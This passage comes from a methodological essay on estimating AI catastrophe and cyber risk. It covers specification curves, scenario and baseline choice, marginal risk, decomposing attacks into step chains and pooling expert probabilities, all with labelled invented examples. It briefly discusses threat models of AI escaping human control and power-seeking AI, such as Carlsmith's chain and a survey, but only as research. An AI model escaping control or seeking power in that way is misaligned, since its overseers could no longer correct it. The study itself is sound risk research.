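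Uncertain rankings are likely to be common in AI risk because there are few outcomes to test the options against. Rohrer and colleagues expect them to be common in social science too, and they object that separate analyses make more work for authors and readers. Four uncertain choices with two options each would need 16 curves. A reasonable compromise is to let uncertain options share a curve if they don't change the estimand, but to report the results for each option separately and give no overall median. This departs from Del Giudice and Gangestad's advice, but it still lets readers see which option moves the estimate.

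### Tests for admitting an option

The analyst should write down a reason for each option before seeing any results. The analyst can still look at data first. Del Giudice and Gangestad suspected that one of their biomarkers was poor and checked it against the other biomarkers and a related gene, but not against depression, the outcome. A ransomware analyst could likewise check insurance claims against company accounts without calculating the total risk.

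Writing down the reason for a choice before running the analysis protects less against bias in a risk model than in a regression. Few people can guess what a regression will show, but the geometric mean of two different positive numbers is always lower than their ordinary average, so an analyst who wants a low estimate knows in advance which to prefer. She should therefore also check whether she would accept the same reason for an option that moved the estimate the other way. If she trusts insurance claims because insurers verify them, she should also trust verified figures that turn out to be higher.

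The option also has to be consistent with the evidence. Using the losses reported to one American agency as the worldwide total fails this test. So does treating the steps of an attack as independent when the evidence shows that attackers who manage the first step are much more likely than others to manage the second.

Some options are defensible only in certain combinations. Suppose the estimand assumes working safeguards, but one option uses an attack success rate measured with the safeguards switched off. That option can stay if the specification also includes the chance that an attacker gets around the safeguards. Without that factor, the specification estimates the risk from an unprotected model. Saraceno and Calcagnì's definition allows for this, since Σ* need not contain every combination of the options.

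Finally, no option should duplicate another. Linde and colleagues imagine a researcher who calculates the mean of a billion observations, leaving out one observation close to the mean, and repeats this a million times with a different omission each time. The million results would agree almost perfectly, but that would not show that the finding is robust. Running a risk model's simulation with 10,000 draws and then with 20,000 is the same kind of duplication. To identify duplicates, the analyst should compare the ideas behind two options rather than their results. If insurance claims and a survey of victims give the same average loss, both should stay because they are independent sources.

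These tests remove options but can't identify missing ones. To find those, Linde and colleagues suggest sorting choices by purpose: selecting the data, turning the data into a measure of the concept, and choosing the statistical method. A list that covers only one of these is probably incomplete. Linde and colleagues also found that published studies often relied on software defaults without reporting them, so the simulation program's settings are worth checking.

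### Why counting specifications does not give a probability

Two of the four ransomware specifications fall below the $3 million limit. That share depends on which specifications the analyst includes, so it does not mean that the model has a 50% chance of meeting the limit. Suppose the analyst adds a third way to combine the experts' answers, the geometric mean of the odds (an event with probability p has odds of p/(1 − p)). For answers of 0.1% and 10%, this gives 1.04%, against 1% for the geometric mean of the probabilities. The two new estimates are $1.04 million and $2.09 million, so the share that passes rises to four out of six without any new evidence about ransomware.

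Rohrer and colleagues call this mistake the "illusion of probability", a term they take from a survey of multiverse plots by Hall and colleagues (2022). Readers tend to assume that a result is more likely to be correct if more specifications produce it. But some specifications may be better than others, and specifications that share inputs tend to agree whether or not they are right. Saraceno and Calcagnì also say the frequencies have no direct probabilistic meaning, because the analyst chose the specifications rather than drawing them at random from a larger population. Hall and colleagues recommend treating every result as possible instead, even if only one specification produces it. This makes sense only if every specification on the curve is justified.

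An analyst who wants a probability has to assign weights to the specifications. Even equal weights depend on how the analyst groups the options. If all six specifications have equal weight, the two geometric methods together get two thirds of the total. If the analyst treats those two methods as one approach and weights it equally with the ordinary average, they get half.

The weights can decide the verdict. In the original set of four, the estimates with the geometric mean average $1.5 million over the two loss figures, and those with the ordinary average come to $7.575 million. If *w* is the weight on the geometric mean, the combined estimate in millions of dollars is

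1.5*w* + 7.575(1 − *w*)

With equal weights, this is $4.5 million, above the limit. With *w* = 0.8, it is $2.7 million, below the limit. The verdict changes at *w* of about 0.75. Publishing that weight may help readers more than a single weighted estimate, because they can judge whether they are that confident in the geometric mean.

The analyst could treat the weights as probabilities only if the specifications were rival accounts of which at most one could be right, and if some weight went to the possibility that all of them are wrong. The weights would have to apply to whole specifications rather than to individual options, since an option may be plausible only alongside certain others. Weather forecasters can weight their models by past accuracy, but there is no comparable record for AI catastrophes, so the weights would come from expert judgement and raise the same questions as the other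 expert judgements. Saraceno and Calcagnì use weights to calculate a barycentre, the distribution that lies closest on average to the distributions from all the specifications. They caution that the barycentre describes the centre of the set and should not be confused with a probability distribution over specifications.

### Whether "defensible" only moves the discretion

Analysts can still bias a multiverse analysis by choosing which options to include. Rohrer and colleagues write that, in the worst case, researchers may call options equivalent or not depending on which answer supports their result. Even honest researchers, they add, may each end up with a different multiverse. Orben and Przybylski (2019) ran a specification curve on three datasets and concluded that digital technology has at most a small association with teenagers' well-being. Twenge and colleagues (2022) questioned some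 of those choices, ran their own curve on the same data, and found a substantial negative association.

Sorting the options also takes judgement, even when everyone is candid. Linde and colleagues reanalysed a study that had used software to detect personality traits in German politicians' speech. The original researchers had tested several algorithms and kept the one that scored best, which suggested that the others were inferior and should be excluded. Linde and colleagues kept other algorithms as equivalent options, partly because the score measured overall accuracy and did not show whether the errors were biased in ways that would distort the later analysis. They acknowledge that others could object to this choice.

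Del Giudice and Gangestad reply that researchers can't sort options as they like, because they have to justify each decision in detail with evidence or theory. Researchers still have discretion, but critics can dispute the specific reasons they give. In the teenagers' case, Twenge and colleagues found their association for girls and social media, while Orben and Przybylski had asked about adolescents and digital technology in general. The two curves partly answered different questions, and writing down the estimands would have made this clear at once. Linde and colleagues would add a review by independent experts, who can reject options before anyone runs the analysis. Letting reviewers add options as well would guard against a list that is too short.

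The list of rejected options, with the reasons, should also be public. A developer who wanted every ransomware estimate to fall below $3 million would then have to explain why an ordinary average of two experts' answers is indefensible. Any reader who found the explanation weak could restore the option within a minute and get estimates of $5.05 million and $10.1 million. Restoring an option is much harder when it needs new answers from experts or test results that only the developer holds.

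## Choosing the scenarios and the baseline

A total risk estimate is a sum over the scenario set, so an analyst who leaves out a scenario has in effect put its risk at zero. For absolute risk, this always makes the total too low, because no scenario can contribute negative harm. For marginal risk, each scenario contributes a difference between two harms, which can be positive or negative. If an AI model helps defenders more than attackers in some scenario, leaving that scenario out makes the total too high. The effect of leaving out scenarios therefore depends partly on the baseline, so an analyst should choose the scenarios and the baseline together.

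### From 560 combinations to nine scenarios

For their cyber estimates, Murray and colleagues classified attacks by who carries them out, whom they hit and how they work. The targets come from official lists of critical sectors, such as healthcare and energy, and the methods include phishing, ransomware and sabotage of industrial equipment. In their methodology paper, they put the number of possible combinations at 560. They used four rules to narrow these to nine scenarios: phishing, data theft, the sale of stolen passwords, denial-of-service attacks (which flood a website with traffic), two kinds of ransomware attack, two kinds of sabotage, and espionage.

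One rule was historical prevalence, which favours attacks that are common in the records. It keeps the largest known sources of loss on the list, which therefore misses less of today's damage than a random selection would. But it tends to lower the estimate of what AI adds, because an attack that AI makes possible for the first time has no history. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this bias. Experts had suggested that an AI agent might attack self-driving cars with a worm that itself runs on AI, a scenario in which the attacker, target and method are all new. Murray and colleagues reply that novel attacks probably make up a fairly small part of the risk over the next 12 months. That defence is reasonable for a one-year estimate but would be weaker for one that covers four years.

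The realism rule removed combinations such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure. These add almost no risk in a world without AI, but the analyst is partly trying to find out whether that changes once hobbyists have a capable model. Judging realism by what attackers can do today therefore lowers the estimate of marginal risk. Murray and colleagues partly allowed for this by modelling the same class of attacker against small and large targets, to see whether AI lets attackers move up to better-defended victims. They found no clear sign of this for ransomware and mixed results for infrastructure. They also point out that attacks that don't happen today, such as unskilled hackers sabotaging a uranium plant, are hard to model. The number of attackers and the number of attempts are both zero, so the analyst has no existing figures to scale up and must justify new ones.

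A third rule kept only scenarios in which Murray and colleagues expected AI to make a noticeable difference. A scenario that AI hardly changes may still do great damage, so dropping it lowers the total for absolute risk. It has little effect on the total for marginal risk if their expectation is right, but that total comes out too high if the rule also drops scenarios in which AI would reduce the damage. The nine scenarios are also a poor sample of cybercrime in general, so applying their average increase to all cybercrime losses would probably overstate what AI adds.

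The expectation can also be wrong. Espionage and ransomware against large firms both passed this rule, but the finished models estimated lower losses from them with the best AI of the time than without AI. Since the rule admitted scenarios where the estimated effect was negative, it may also have excluded some where the effect would have been large.

Finally, Murray and colleagues removed scenarios that were very similar to others. This prevents double counting when two scenarios describe the same attacks in different words. For example, their scenario for stolen passwords includes the damage from ransomware attacks that use those passwords, so adding a separate scenario for ransomware with purchased passwords would count the same losses twice. But similar attacks on different victims cause separate losses, so removing one scenario lowers the total unless the analyst widens the other to cover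 both groups of victims.

These biases mostly lower the estimates, except for the exclusion of scenarios where AI helps defenders. For simplicity, Murray and colleagues measured harm only in dollars of economic damage, which also lowers the estimates because an attack on infrastructure could also kill people. They do not claim to have covered all cyber risk. They often had to narrow a scenario to model it accurately, and they say covering much more of the risk would take many more models.

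### The bias from scenarios nobody imagined

An analyst using the four rules chooses among attacks that someone has already thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between catastrophes that have happened, those that people have imagined but that have not happened, and those that nobody has imagined. It proposes a regular process for imagining more catastrophes. One group writes detailed accounts of possible catastrophes, and insurance underwriters then estimate how often each would happen and how much it would cost. An American terrorism insurance programme already does something similar. It asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta, although no such attack has taken place.

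Carpenter and colleagues then derive how far an analyst who skips this process will be off, compared with one who goes through it:

bias = Σ (π*ₖ* − 1) × λ*ₖ* × ξ*ₖ*

The sum runs over the imagined catastrophes *k*. For each, λ is the number of times a year it would happen on average, ξ is the average loss when it does, and π is the chance that the analyst would have taken it into account anyway. Suppose the process produces a scenario that would happen once in 200 years and cost $10 billion, for an expected loss of $50 million a year. If the analyst had a 30% chance of including it without help, the bias is (0.3 − 1) × $50 million, or −$35 million a year.

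Since π can't be more than 1, no term in the sum can be positive. Adding more scenarios therefore never offsets the bias from the ones already missing. This follows almost directly from the assumptions, though. The formula treats the underwriters' figures as right on average, but there is no real catastrophe to check them against. If they are too high, the analyst who never imagined the scenario could be closer to the truth. The formula also measures the gap between two analysts' estimates, not between an estimate and the true risk. Neither total includes the catastrophes that nobody has imagined, so even the better one may be far too low.

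Carpenter and colleagues also show that an analyst who leaves out the process underestimates the variance by an amount that grows with the square of the loss. The scenario above has the same expected loss, $50 million a year, as one that happens every two years and costs $100 million, so omitting either lowers the total equally. But if the losses are fixed at those amounts, omitting the rare one removes 100 times as much variance. A list without rare, very large catastrophes therefore gives an average that is too low and an interval that is too narrow.

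### Short lists, long lists and allowances

An analyst can deal with missing scenarios by keeping the list short and analyzing it well, making it longer, or adding an allowance for whatever it leaves out. The invented figures below show the damage a new model adds in a year, with a limit of $3 million.

| Scenario set | Estimate | Below the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Short list of three scenarios | $1.2 million | Yes |
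| Long list of eight scenarios | $1.9 million | Yes |
| Long list, assumed to cover 80% of the added damage | $2.4 million | Yes |
| Long list, assumed to cover 50% of the added damage | $3.8 million | No |

A short list of scenarios leaves experts more time for each one, which should improve the evidence. For one ransomware scenario, Murray and colleagues needed 50 estimates from each expert, each estimate with a range and a rationale, and the work could take an expert up to a month part-time. At that rate, nine scenarios could take most of a year. A short list is also enough for some purposes. A company that wants to know which defence would prevent the most ransomware losses doesn't need a scenario about espionage.

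A long list of scenarios misses less but has more chances to overlap, and the evidence for each scenario is likely to be thinner, as with the eight for which Murray and colleagues relied on simulated experts. A long list helps most when the extra scenarios differ in kind from those already listed, since a fifth kind of ransomware attack will usually add less than the first attack on a power grid. Carpenter and colleagues find that imagining new scenarios is most useful in the early rounds if other analysts gradually become aware of the same dangers on their own.

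Neither kind of list shows what it has left out. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, concludes that many current methods may in effect give lower bounds on risk. A lower bound can help identify the main pathways or compare ways of reducing the risk, but it is less suitable for setting a limit or showing that a model is safe, because those tasks call for an upper bound or a worst case. There is also no objective test for whether a list is long enough. Coverage is partial even in cybersecurity, which has established ways of classifying attacks, and scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system have no historical cases to build on.

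Because the total for the listed scenarios is a lower bound on the risk, a model fails if that total exceeds the limit, but it may also fail if the total stays below it. This holds only if the estimates for the listed scenarios are not too high and, for marginal risk, if AI would not reduce the harm in the missing scenarios overall. If experts overestimate the damage from ransomware by a factor of ten, for example, the total will be too high even if the list leaves out half of all attacks.

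An allowance tries to correct for the missing part. The simplest version divides the listed total by the share *c* of the risk that the analyst thinks the list covers:

total = listed total / *c*

With *c* = 0.5 the estimate doubles, and with *c* = 0.1 it rises by an order of magnitude. An analyst who adds no allowance has set *c* to 1, which is the hardest value to defend. The methodology paper by Murray and colleagues suggests a similar adjustment to the limit, in which the analyst works out how the modelled scenarios relate to the broader category they represent, then converts the category's limit into one for those scenarios. If the list covers half of the risk, comparing $1.9 million with $1.5 million leads to the same conclusion as comparing $3.8 million with $3 million.

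The same idea applies within a scenario. When attackers can complete a step in several ways, analysts normally include a "leak" term for ways the model does not list. Suppose an attacker can get into a network by tricking an employee, which works 10% of the time, or by exploiting a software flaw, which works 20% of the time. If the two are independent and the attacker tries both, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28%. A leak of 5% for all other methods raises it to 1 − 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 32%. Murray and colleagues set the leak to zero for simplicity and acknowledge that they have not included every possible path to success.

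The weakness of an allowance is that somebody has to choose *c*. For cybercrime, an analyst could compare present losses in the listed scenarios with an independent estimate of all losses. That gives the list's share of present losses, but its share of the losses AI adds could be quite different, particularly if the list favours historically common attacks. For unprecedented catastrophes, the analyst has only judgement. Carpenter and colleagues warn that people who have spent time imagining disasters may become overconfident and underestimate what they have missed. So an analyst may choose too small an allowance just because the list is long.

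Despite this weakness, the allowance belongs in the multiverse, because leaving it out implies an assumption that few analysts would defend explicitly. Since nobody knows *c*, the analyst should also report the value at which the verdict changes, which in the table is 1.9/3, or about 63%. Readers can then judge whether eight scenarios plausibly capture nearly two thirds of the added damage.

### Three measures of one model's risk

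Let R₀ be the risk in a world without AI, Rₑ the risk with the models that are already available, and Rₙ the risk once the new model is available too. An analyst can report three measures, each with its own specification curve:

- the absolute risk, Rₙ
- the risk added to a world without AI, Rₙ − R₀
- the risk added to the models already available, Rₙ − Rₑ

The next table follows five invented releases, from model A to model E. The figures are yearly chances of a catastrophic attack, in 10,000.

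| Newest model | Absolute risk | Added to a world without AI | Added to the models already available |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | – | – |
| A | 2.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| B | 3.6 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| C | 4.4 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| D | 5.2 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| E | 6.0 | 4.0 | 0.8 |

Model E scores 6.0 on absolute risk and 0.8 on the risk it adds beyond the models already available, a ratio of 7.5. This ratio has no upper limit, because a model that matches an existing one adds almost no risk, however dangerous both are.

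Absolute risk matters to potential victims, and other industries usually state their limits in those terms. For example, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites an American aviation rule that failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. But such a failure comes from the aircraft itself, whereas an AI-assisted attack also depends on attackers, some of whom would be active anyway. If a regulator applied an absolute limit of 1 in 10,000 to the releases in the table, every model would fail, because the risk exceeds that limit even in a world without AI.

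An absolute estimate also needs a longer scenario set, because the total includes attacks that AI does not affect. The analyst can leave these attacks out of a marginal estimate, because they add the same amount to both sides of the subtraction and cancel.

Comparing the new model with a world without AI avoids counting that background risk. It also measures how much risk AI as a whole has added, from a baseline that doesn't change when new models are released. But it attributes to the newest model increases that earlier models caused. Of the 4.0 in the last row, 3.2 would remain if the developer of model E cancelled its release.

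Defenders of the third measure argue that a developer or regulator deciding on a release can only affect what happens afterwards, so they should ask what the release changes. On this view, blocking a model that gives attackers nothing new would deprive its users of the benefits without protecting anyone. Kapoor and colleagues (2024), whose work the open-problems review cites, apply this reasoning to models that anyone can download. Their framework is for assessing how much risk such models add compared with closed models and non-AI sources.

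European transport regulation offers a precedent called GAMAB, from the French for "overall at least as good". A new system may not introduce more risk than the existing state of the art, so a series of new systems cannot raise the total. This supports a stricter rule than the one in the table, where a limit of 1 in 10,000 on added risk allows a new increase with every release. New transport systems also often replace old ones, but releasing an AI model doesn't take earlier models away from attackers, particularly those they have already downloaded.

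### The moving baseline

All five releases in the table stay within that limit of 1 in 10,000 on the risk added to that of existing models, yet the chance of an attack triples because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, citing Alaga and Chen (2025), calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which the absolute risk across all developers' models could rise undetected.

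The review finds that developers use several different baselines, and each has its own effect on the result:

- **Human performance.** A model that is no better than a human expert appears to add little. But if experts are rare and the model is available to everyone, the number of capable attackers may still rise sharply.
- **An earlier state of the world.** If the developer keeps the date fixed, later estimates include all the increases since then. If it moves the date forward, some of them disappear.
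- **The company's own previous model.** Frequent releases make each step small. A company that has fallen behind its competitors may instead report a large step, even though attackers could already get the same help elsewhere.
- **Competitors' models.** The added risk is low whenever a competitor offers something similar, and each company's releases can make the next company's estimate lower.

Comparing a model with a competitor's can also make an increase in risk disappear altogether. Suppose two companies are about to release equally capable models. The chance of an attack is 2.0 in 10,000 if neither releases its model and 2.8 in 10,000 if either or both do. If each company assumes the other will go ahead, each can correctly report that its own model adds nothing, even though the two models together add 0.8 in 10,000.

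These problems come from how people use marginal risk, and better records could solve part of them. When every estimate starts where the previous one ended, the increases add up to the total increase since before AI:

(R₁ − R₀) + (R₂ − R₁) + … + (R*ₙ* − R*ₙ*₋₁) = R*ₙ* − R₀

A regulator could therefore limit the increase from each release and also keep a running total. This works only if all developers report their estimates and use the same sequence of baselines, but the review finds no baseline that they share. Until they do, a developer can publish R₀, Rₑ and Rₙ rather than only a difference between two of them, so that readers can calculate all three measures and see whether the level is rising.

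### Finding a baseline without AI

Murray and colleagues use as their baseline a world in which attackers have no AI or get only negligible help from it. Any AI they do have cannot solve even the easiest of the benchmark tasks used to measure its capabilities. The marginal risk is the increase in harm over this baseline when every attacker in the scenario makes full use of AI. Murray and colleagues built the baseline mostly from statistics covering the previous two to three years, arguing that attackers had not yet adopted AI widely in that period and that the models were weak. In May 2024, for example, GPT-4o solved only 12.5% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking-competition problems.

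If some attackers were already getting useful help from AI in those years, the baseline is too high and the estimate of what AI adds is too low. This error is likely to grow as analysts use newer data. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* predicts that data on attacks without AI will become harder to obtain, because attackers are building AI into their operations in ways that outsiders can't easily see. Databases of software vulnerabilities typically don't record whether AI played a part, even when other sources confirm that it did.

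Keeping an old baseline avoids this problem but creates another, because crime also changes for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. Murray and colleagues note that ransom payments can fluctuate wildly from year to year. They give the example of Cl0p, a ransomware group that used to both encrypt and steal its victims' files and now increasingly just steals them. An analyst who subtracted 2023 losses from 2027 losses would attribute all such changes to AI, and the resulting estimate of AI's effect could be too high or too low.

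Experiments that give AI to only some participants can recreate the missing baseline. According to the workshop paper, they may become the only way to estimate what AI adds. But Murray and colleagues point out that nobody can run a realistic experiment with elite state hackers spying on real targets. Scenarios in which an AI system escapes human control can't happen without AI, so their absolute risk is the same as the risk added to a world without AI.

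Even with good data, a marginal estimate can go wrong if the analyst estimates the two worlds in different ways. Murray and colleagues suspect that this partly explains why AI appeared to reduce losses in two of their scenarios. Another reason was that the simulated experts expected current AI tools to cause some attackers more trouble than they were worth. But those experts also tended to give narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline had, and this alone can lower an average. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the model calculates the mean from the lowest value *a*, the most likely value *m* and the highest value *b*:

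mean = (*a* + 4*m* + *b*) / 6

Suppose the baseline has a most likely value of 10 attackers, a range from 4 to 100, and a mean of 24. A simulated expert says AI raises the most likely value to 12, with a range from 6 to 18, which gives a mean of 12. The expert believes AI attracts more attackers, but the mean falls by half. To prevent this, an analyst can ask the same people about both the baseline and the AI scenario, and have them explain any change in the range as well as in the most likely value.

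## Choosing the decomposition and the aggregation rule

After fixing the scenarios and the baseline, the analyst needs a probability that each scenario leads to harm. An expert can judge that probability directly, or the analyst can split the scenario into steps, collect a probability for each step and multiply them. If several experts answer, the analyst also has to combine their answers, either before or after the multiplication. These choices can shift an estimate by an order of magnitude even if nobody changes their mind about the facts.

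### One judgement or a chain of steps

A direct judgement is quick and can take in everything the expert knows, including routes to harm that nobody has listed, but it is hard to check. Suppose two experts both put the chance of a successful attack at 5%. One thinks that attackers rarely get into the network but nearly always succeed once inside, and the other thinks the reverse. If a new study shows that getting in is easy, the first expert should raise the estimate a great deal and the second hardly at all. An analyst who has only the two 5% estimates can't tell that they should change by different amounts.

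A chain of steps makes the difference visible. It rests on the product rule, in which s₁, s₂ and so on stand for success at each step and the vertical bar means "given that":

P(s) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × P(s₃ | s₁, s₂) × …

The chain rule holds for any events, so a correct four-step chain, a correct forty-step chain and a correct direct judgement all give the same probability. When estimates differ, the difference comes from the values people put in.

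The easiest mistake is to forget the conditions. Suppose, in an invented case, that half of all firms have weak defences, and an attacker succeeds at each step against them 80% of the time. The other half have strong defences, and the figure is 20%. Averaged over all firms, every step has a 50% chance of success, so an analyst who multiplies three of these averages gets 12.5%. The true chance is the average of 0.8³ and 0.2³, which is 26%. Attackers who pass the first step are mostly inside weak firms, so their chance at the second step is 68%, not 50%, and at the third it is 76%. The error grows with the length of the chain:

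| Steps | Product of the average step probabilities | True chance | True chance divided by the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.5% | 26% | 2 |
| 6 | 1.6% | 13% | 8 |
| 10 | 0.10% | 5.4% | 55 |

Dependence can also make the product of the averages too high. This happens if breaking into a network tends to alert the defenders, which makes the next step harder.

To keep the questions simple, Murray and colleagues asked their experts for the probability of each step conditional only on the one before. They argue that this loses nothing, since an attacker who fails at any step fails the whole attack. That is right as long as the experts take "the attacker has just succeeded at step two" to mean that step one succeeded as well. In the example above, an expert who pictured only the previous step would answer 68% for the third step too, and the probability for the whole chain would be 23% instead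 of 26%. The gap is small here but would widen in a longer chain.

Their experts also estimated each probability for an AI model with a stated benchmark score. This accounts for one cause of dependence between the probabilities, which is that a model good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. It doesn't account for other causes, such as weak defences at the target.

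Uncertainty about the values themselves raises a similar problem. If experts have underrated AI at one step, they have probably underrated it at several. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* reports that most current models nevertheless treat their parameters as independent, an assumption that is rarely justified. Accounting for the dependence is laborious because each pair of parameters may need its own estimated correlation, and five parameters make 10 pairs while ten make 45. Sometimes the correlations are so uncertain that there is no point in including them.

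### More steps and more routes

Adding a step to a chain multiplies the estimate by a probability of at most 1, so the result usually falls unless the other values rise to compensate. Four steps at 50% each give 6.25%. If each step is split in two and experts again answer 50% for each, the eight steps give about 0.4%, a sixteenth as much, for the same attack. To keep the estimate at 6.25%, they would have to answer about 71% for each step. An analyst who splits a step therefore can't reuse its old value for both parts, and should check that the two new values multiply to something close to it.

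The chain should also include a step only if the attack fails without it. Murray and colleagues applied this test to the 14 types of attacker behaviour in MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of hacking methods, and dropped any that did not meet it. They sometimes did not count evading defences as a separate step, because the experts' estimates for the other steps already allowed for it. They kept the steps broad where nobody knows how the attacker works, as with elite state hackers.

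To save effort, they also did not ask for new values at steps where attackers without AI already succeed at least 85% of the time. Keeping the old value at one such step can make the estimate too low by a factor of at most 1/0.85, or about 1.18. With four such steps, the factor could be as high as 1.9.

Every step in these models either succeeds or fails. A real attacker may succeed partly, for example by getting in but leaving traces that make later steps harder. The chain leaves out partial success unless the experts allow for it in their answers.

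Alternative routes have the opposite effect to extra steps. In the earlier example, an attacker who tries two independent ways into a network, with chances of 10% and 20%, has a 28% chance of getting in. Murray and colleagues call this an OR node, and distinguish it from a CHOICE node, where any one method is enough but the attacker has time or resources to try only one. If attackers choose evenly between the two methods, the chance falls to 15%. The chance for an attacker who tries both also falls if the same firms tend to block both methods, because the second attempt then adds less. In the extreme case, where the less effective method works only at firms where the other one also works, trying both gives 20%. Ignoring positive dependence therefore makes the estimate too low for a chain of required steps and too high for a set of alternative routes.

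Their models allow for alternative methods within some steps but not for different paths through the whole attack. If an attacker could try three independent paths, each with a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 14%. A model that included only one of those paths would give 5%, however carefully the experts had judged it.

### Conditions that change over time

A chain with fixed probabilities describes one moment. Suppose the chance of an attack is 2% this year and the estimand covers four years. If nothing changes, the chance over the four years is 7.8%. It is 3.7% if better defences halve the annual chance each year, and 27% if better AI doubles the annual chance each year.

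An analyst can estimate every step separately for each year, but this multiplies the number of answers needed from experts. Or the analyst can use a model that doesn't change over time and redo it often, though participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* doubted that the field has the resources to keep up. Murray and colleagues left out defenders' responses because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster. If defenders catch up during the period the estimate covers, the estimate will be too high.

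Time also matters when one event can prevent another. Philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) contains probably the best-known chain in this field. Its six steps run from advanced AI becoming feasible to its pursuit of power ending in permanent catastrophe for humanity, and Carlsmith's probabilities for them multiply to about 5% by 2070. In 2022 a health economist put a version of these questions to 42 readers of websites popular with people who worry about AI risk. This version assumed that such AI would be invented, and it separated disasters caused by AI escaping control from those caused by people deliberately using AI to do harm.

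Like Carlsmith's, the chain in the survey contains no dates. It gives the chance that events lead to catastrophe but doesn't account for whether something else might stop them first. The economist therefore built a second model as a race between three outcomes: a catastrophe from AI out of control, an unrelated catastrophe such as a nuclear war, and a technical solution that removes the risk of losing control. The economist simulated this race thousands of times, drawing the timing of each event from the survey answers, and recorded which outcome came first. The step probabilities stayed fixed at their averages, so only the treatment of time differed. The estimated risk from AI out of control fell by about a third, from 9.8% to 6.7%.

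The respondents' median year was between 2054 and 2057 for a catastrophe and 2060 for a solution, so a model that used only the medians would always have the solution arrive just too late. Drawing from the full range of answers included the views of the roughly one-fifth of respondents who expected the solution first. Moving the date of invention from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk, since it left more time to find a solution.

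The fall to 6.7% depends on the strong assumption that the solution arrives all at once and works perfectly, whereas real progress might reduce the risk gradually or only for some systems. Part of the fall also comes from runs in which another disaster struck first, so the fall overstates how much safer people would be. Still, the economist did not revise any of the survey's probabilities. The difference came from an assumption in the original chain that nobody had to state because the chain had no dates.

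### The dispute over long chains

Critics say that long chains push estimates down artificially. One reason is that people who feel any extreme answer would be overconfident tend to stay near the middle of the scale, and six middling probabilities multiply to a small number. Another is that people find it hard to condition properly. By the fifth question they have to imagine a world in which four alarming things have already happened, and many will still answer as if they hadn't.

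Another objection is that the result depends on how the question is framed. Nate Soares, who works on AI risk, pointed out in 2022 that Carlsmith's chain treats catastrophe as the outcome that requires every step to occur. One could instead assume that catastrophe is the default and list what has to go right to prevent it. Someone who answers 60% to six questions about steps towards catastrophe gets a risk of 4.7%, but answering 60% to six questions about steps towards safety gives a 4.7% chance of safety and a 95.3% risk. Middling answers therefore make whichever outcome the analyst puts at the end of the chain look unlikely.

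Defenders reply that multiplying is not a bias in itself. If an attack requires six things to happen, its probability is the product of six conditional probabilities, and anyone who thinks there are other routes should add them to the model. They also say that chains expose assumptions that a direct judgement hides. In the survey, for example, the 14 self-described experts gave higher estimates of the total risk than the other respondents, and nearly all of the difference came from one step, whether an AI system that had escaped control and gained some resources could go on to disempower humanity. The experts put this at about three in four, and the others at about one in two. The overall estimates alone would not have shown the economist where the groups disagreed.

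The survey also asked for a direct estimate of the total, which allows a rough test of the critics' claim. The direct estimate was close to the product of the average answers for the steps, so breaking the risk into steps didn't noticeably lower the result for this group. However, people who answer both kinds of question in one sitting may adjust one answer to fit the other.

More detail is hardest to justify where evidence is thin. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* warns that finer steps can then give a false sense of accuracy and make results highly sensitive to poorly grounded values. But fewer steps don't remove the difficulty, because experts must then fill in the missing detail by intuition. Murray and colleagues kept their chains to 14 steps at most, so an expert who judged "moving across the network" had to imagine every occasion on which the attacker would do so and estimate the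 chance of succeeding at all of them. A longer chain would have listed these occasions. Murray and colleagues concede that the quality of the answers may have suffered.

Nobody has shown how many steps an estimate of AI catastrophe should be broken into for the greatest accuracy, so the multiverse should include more than one option. A direct judgement, a short chain and a long chain would be a reasonable set. The analyst should show the experts the product of their answers and ask whether they believe it. If an expert says 5% directly and the chain gives 0.2%, at least one of those answers is wrong, and it is better to find out which before averaging anything.

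### Five ways to combine the experts

When several experts estimate the same probability, the analyst needs a rule that turns their answers into one. Five rules are common:

- The **arithmetic mean** is the ordinary average.
- The **median** is the middle answer when they stand in order of size.
- The **geometric mean** is the *n*th root of the product of *n* answers.
- The **geometric mean of odds** takes the geometric mean of the experts' odds and converts the result back into a probability.
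- The **trimmed mean** drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest answers and averages the rest.

Suppose five experts put the chance of an attack at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 40%. The next table shows the result under each rule, and how it changes if the highest answer is 80% instead or the lowest is 0.001%. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest answers.

| Rule | Original answers | Highest answer becomes 80% | Lowest answer becomes 0.001% |
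|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 8.7% | 16.7% | 8.7% |
| Median | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Geometric mean | 1.3% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.5% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Trimmed mean | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

The arithmetic mean follows the highest expert because one person contributes 40 of the 43.6 percentage points in the total. With five experts, it is always at least a fifth of the highest answer. The lowest expert has little effect on it and could divide their answer by 100 without moving the result by a tenth of a percentage point. The geometric mean averages the logarithms, so it treats differences between answers as ratios. Doubling any one answer, high or low, multiplies the result by the fifth root of 2, or about 1.15. Very small answers can therefore pull the result down sharply, and a single zero makes it zero.

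Which rule is justified depends on why the experts disagree. If each expert has a different theory of how the attack would work, exactly one theory is right, and the analyst gives the theories equal weight, the correct probability is the arithmetic mean. For example, if someone tosses a fair coin to choose between a coin that lands heads 99% of the time and one that lands heads 1% of the time, the chance of heads is 50%, the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean gives 9.9% for heads and 9.9% for tails, but the two probabilities must add up to 100%.

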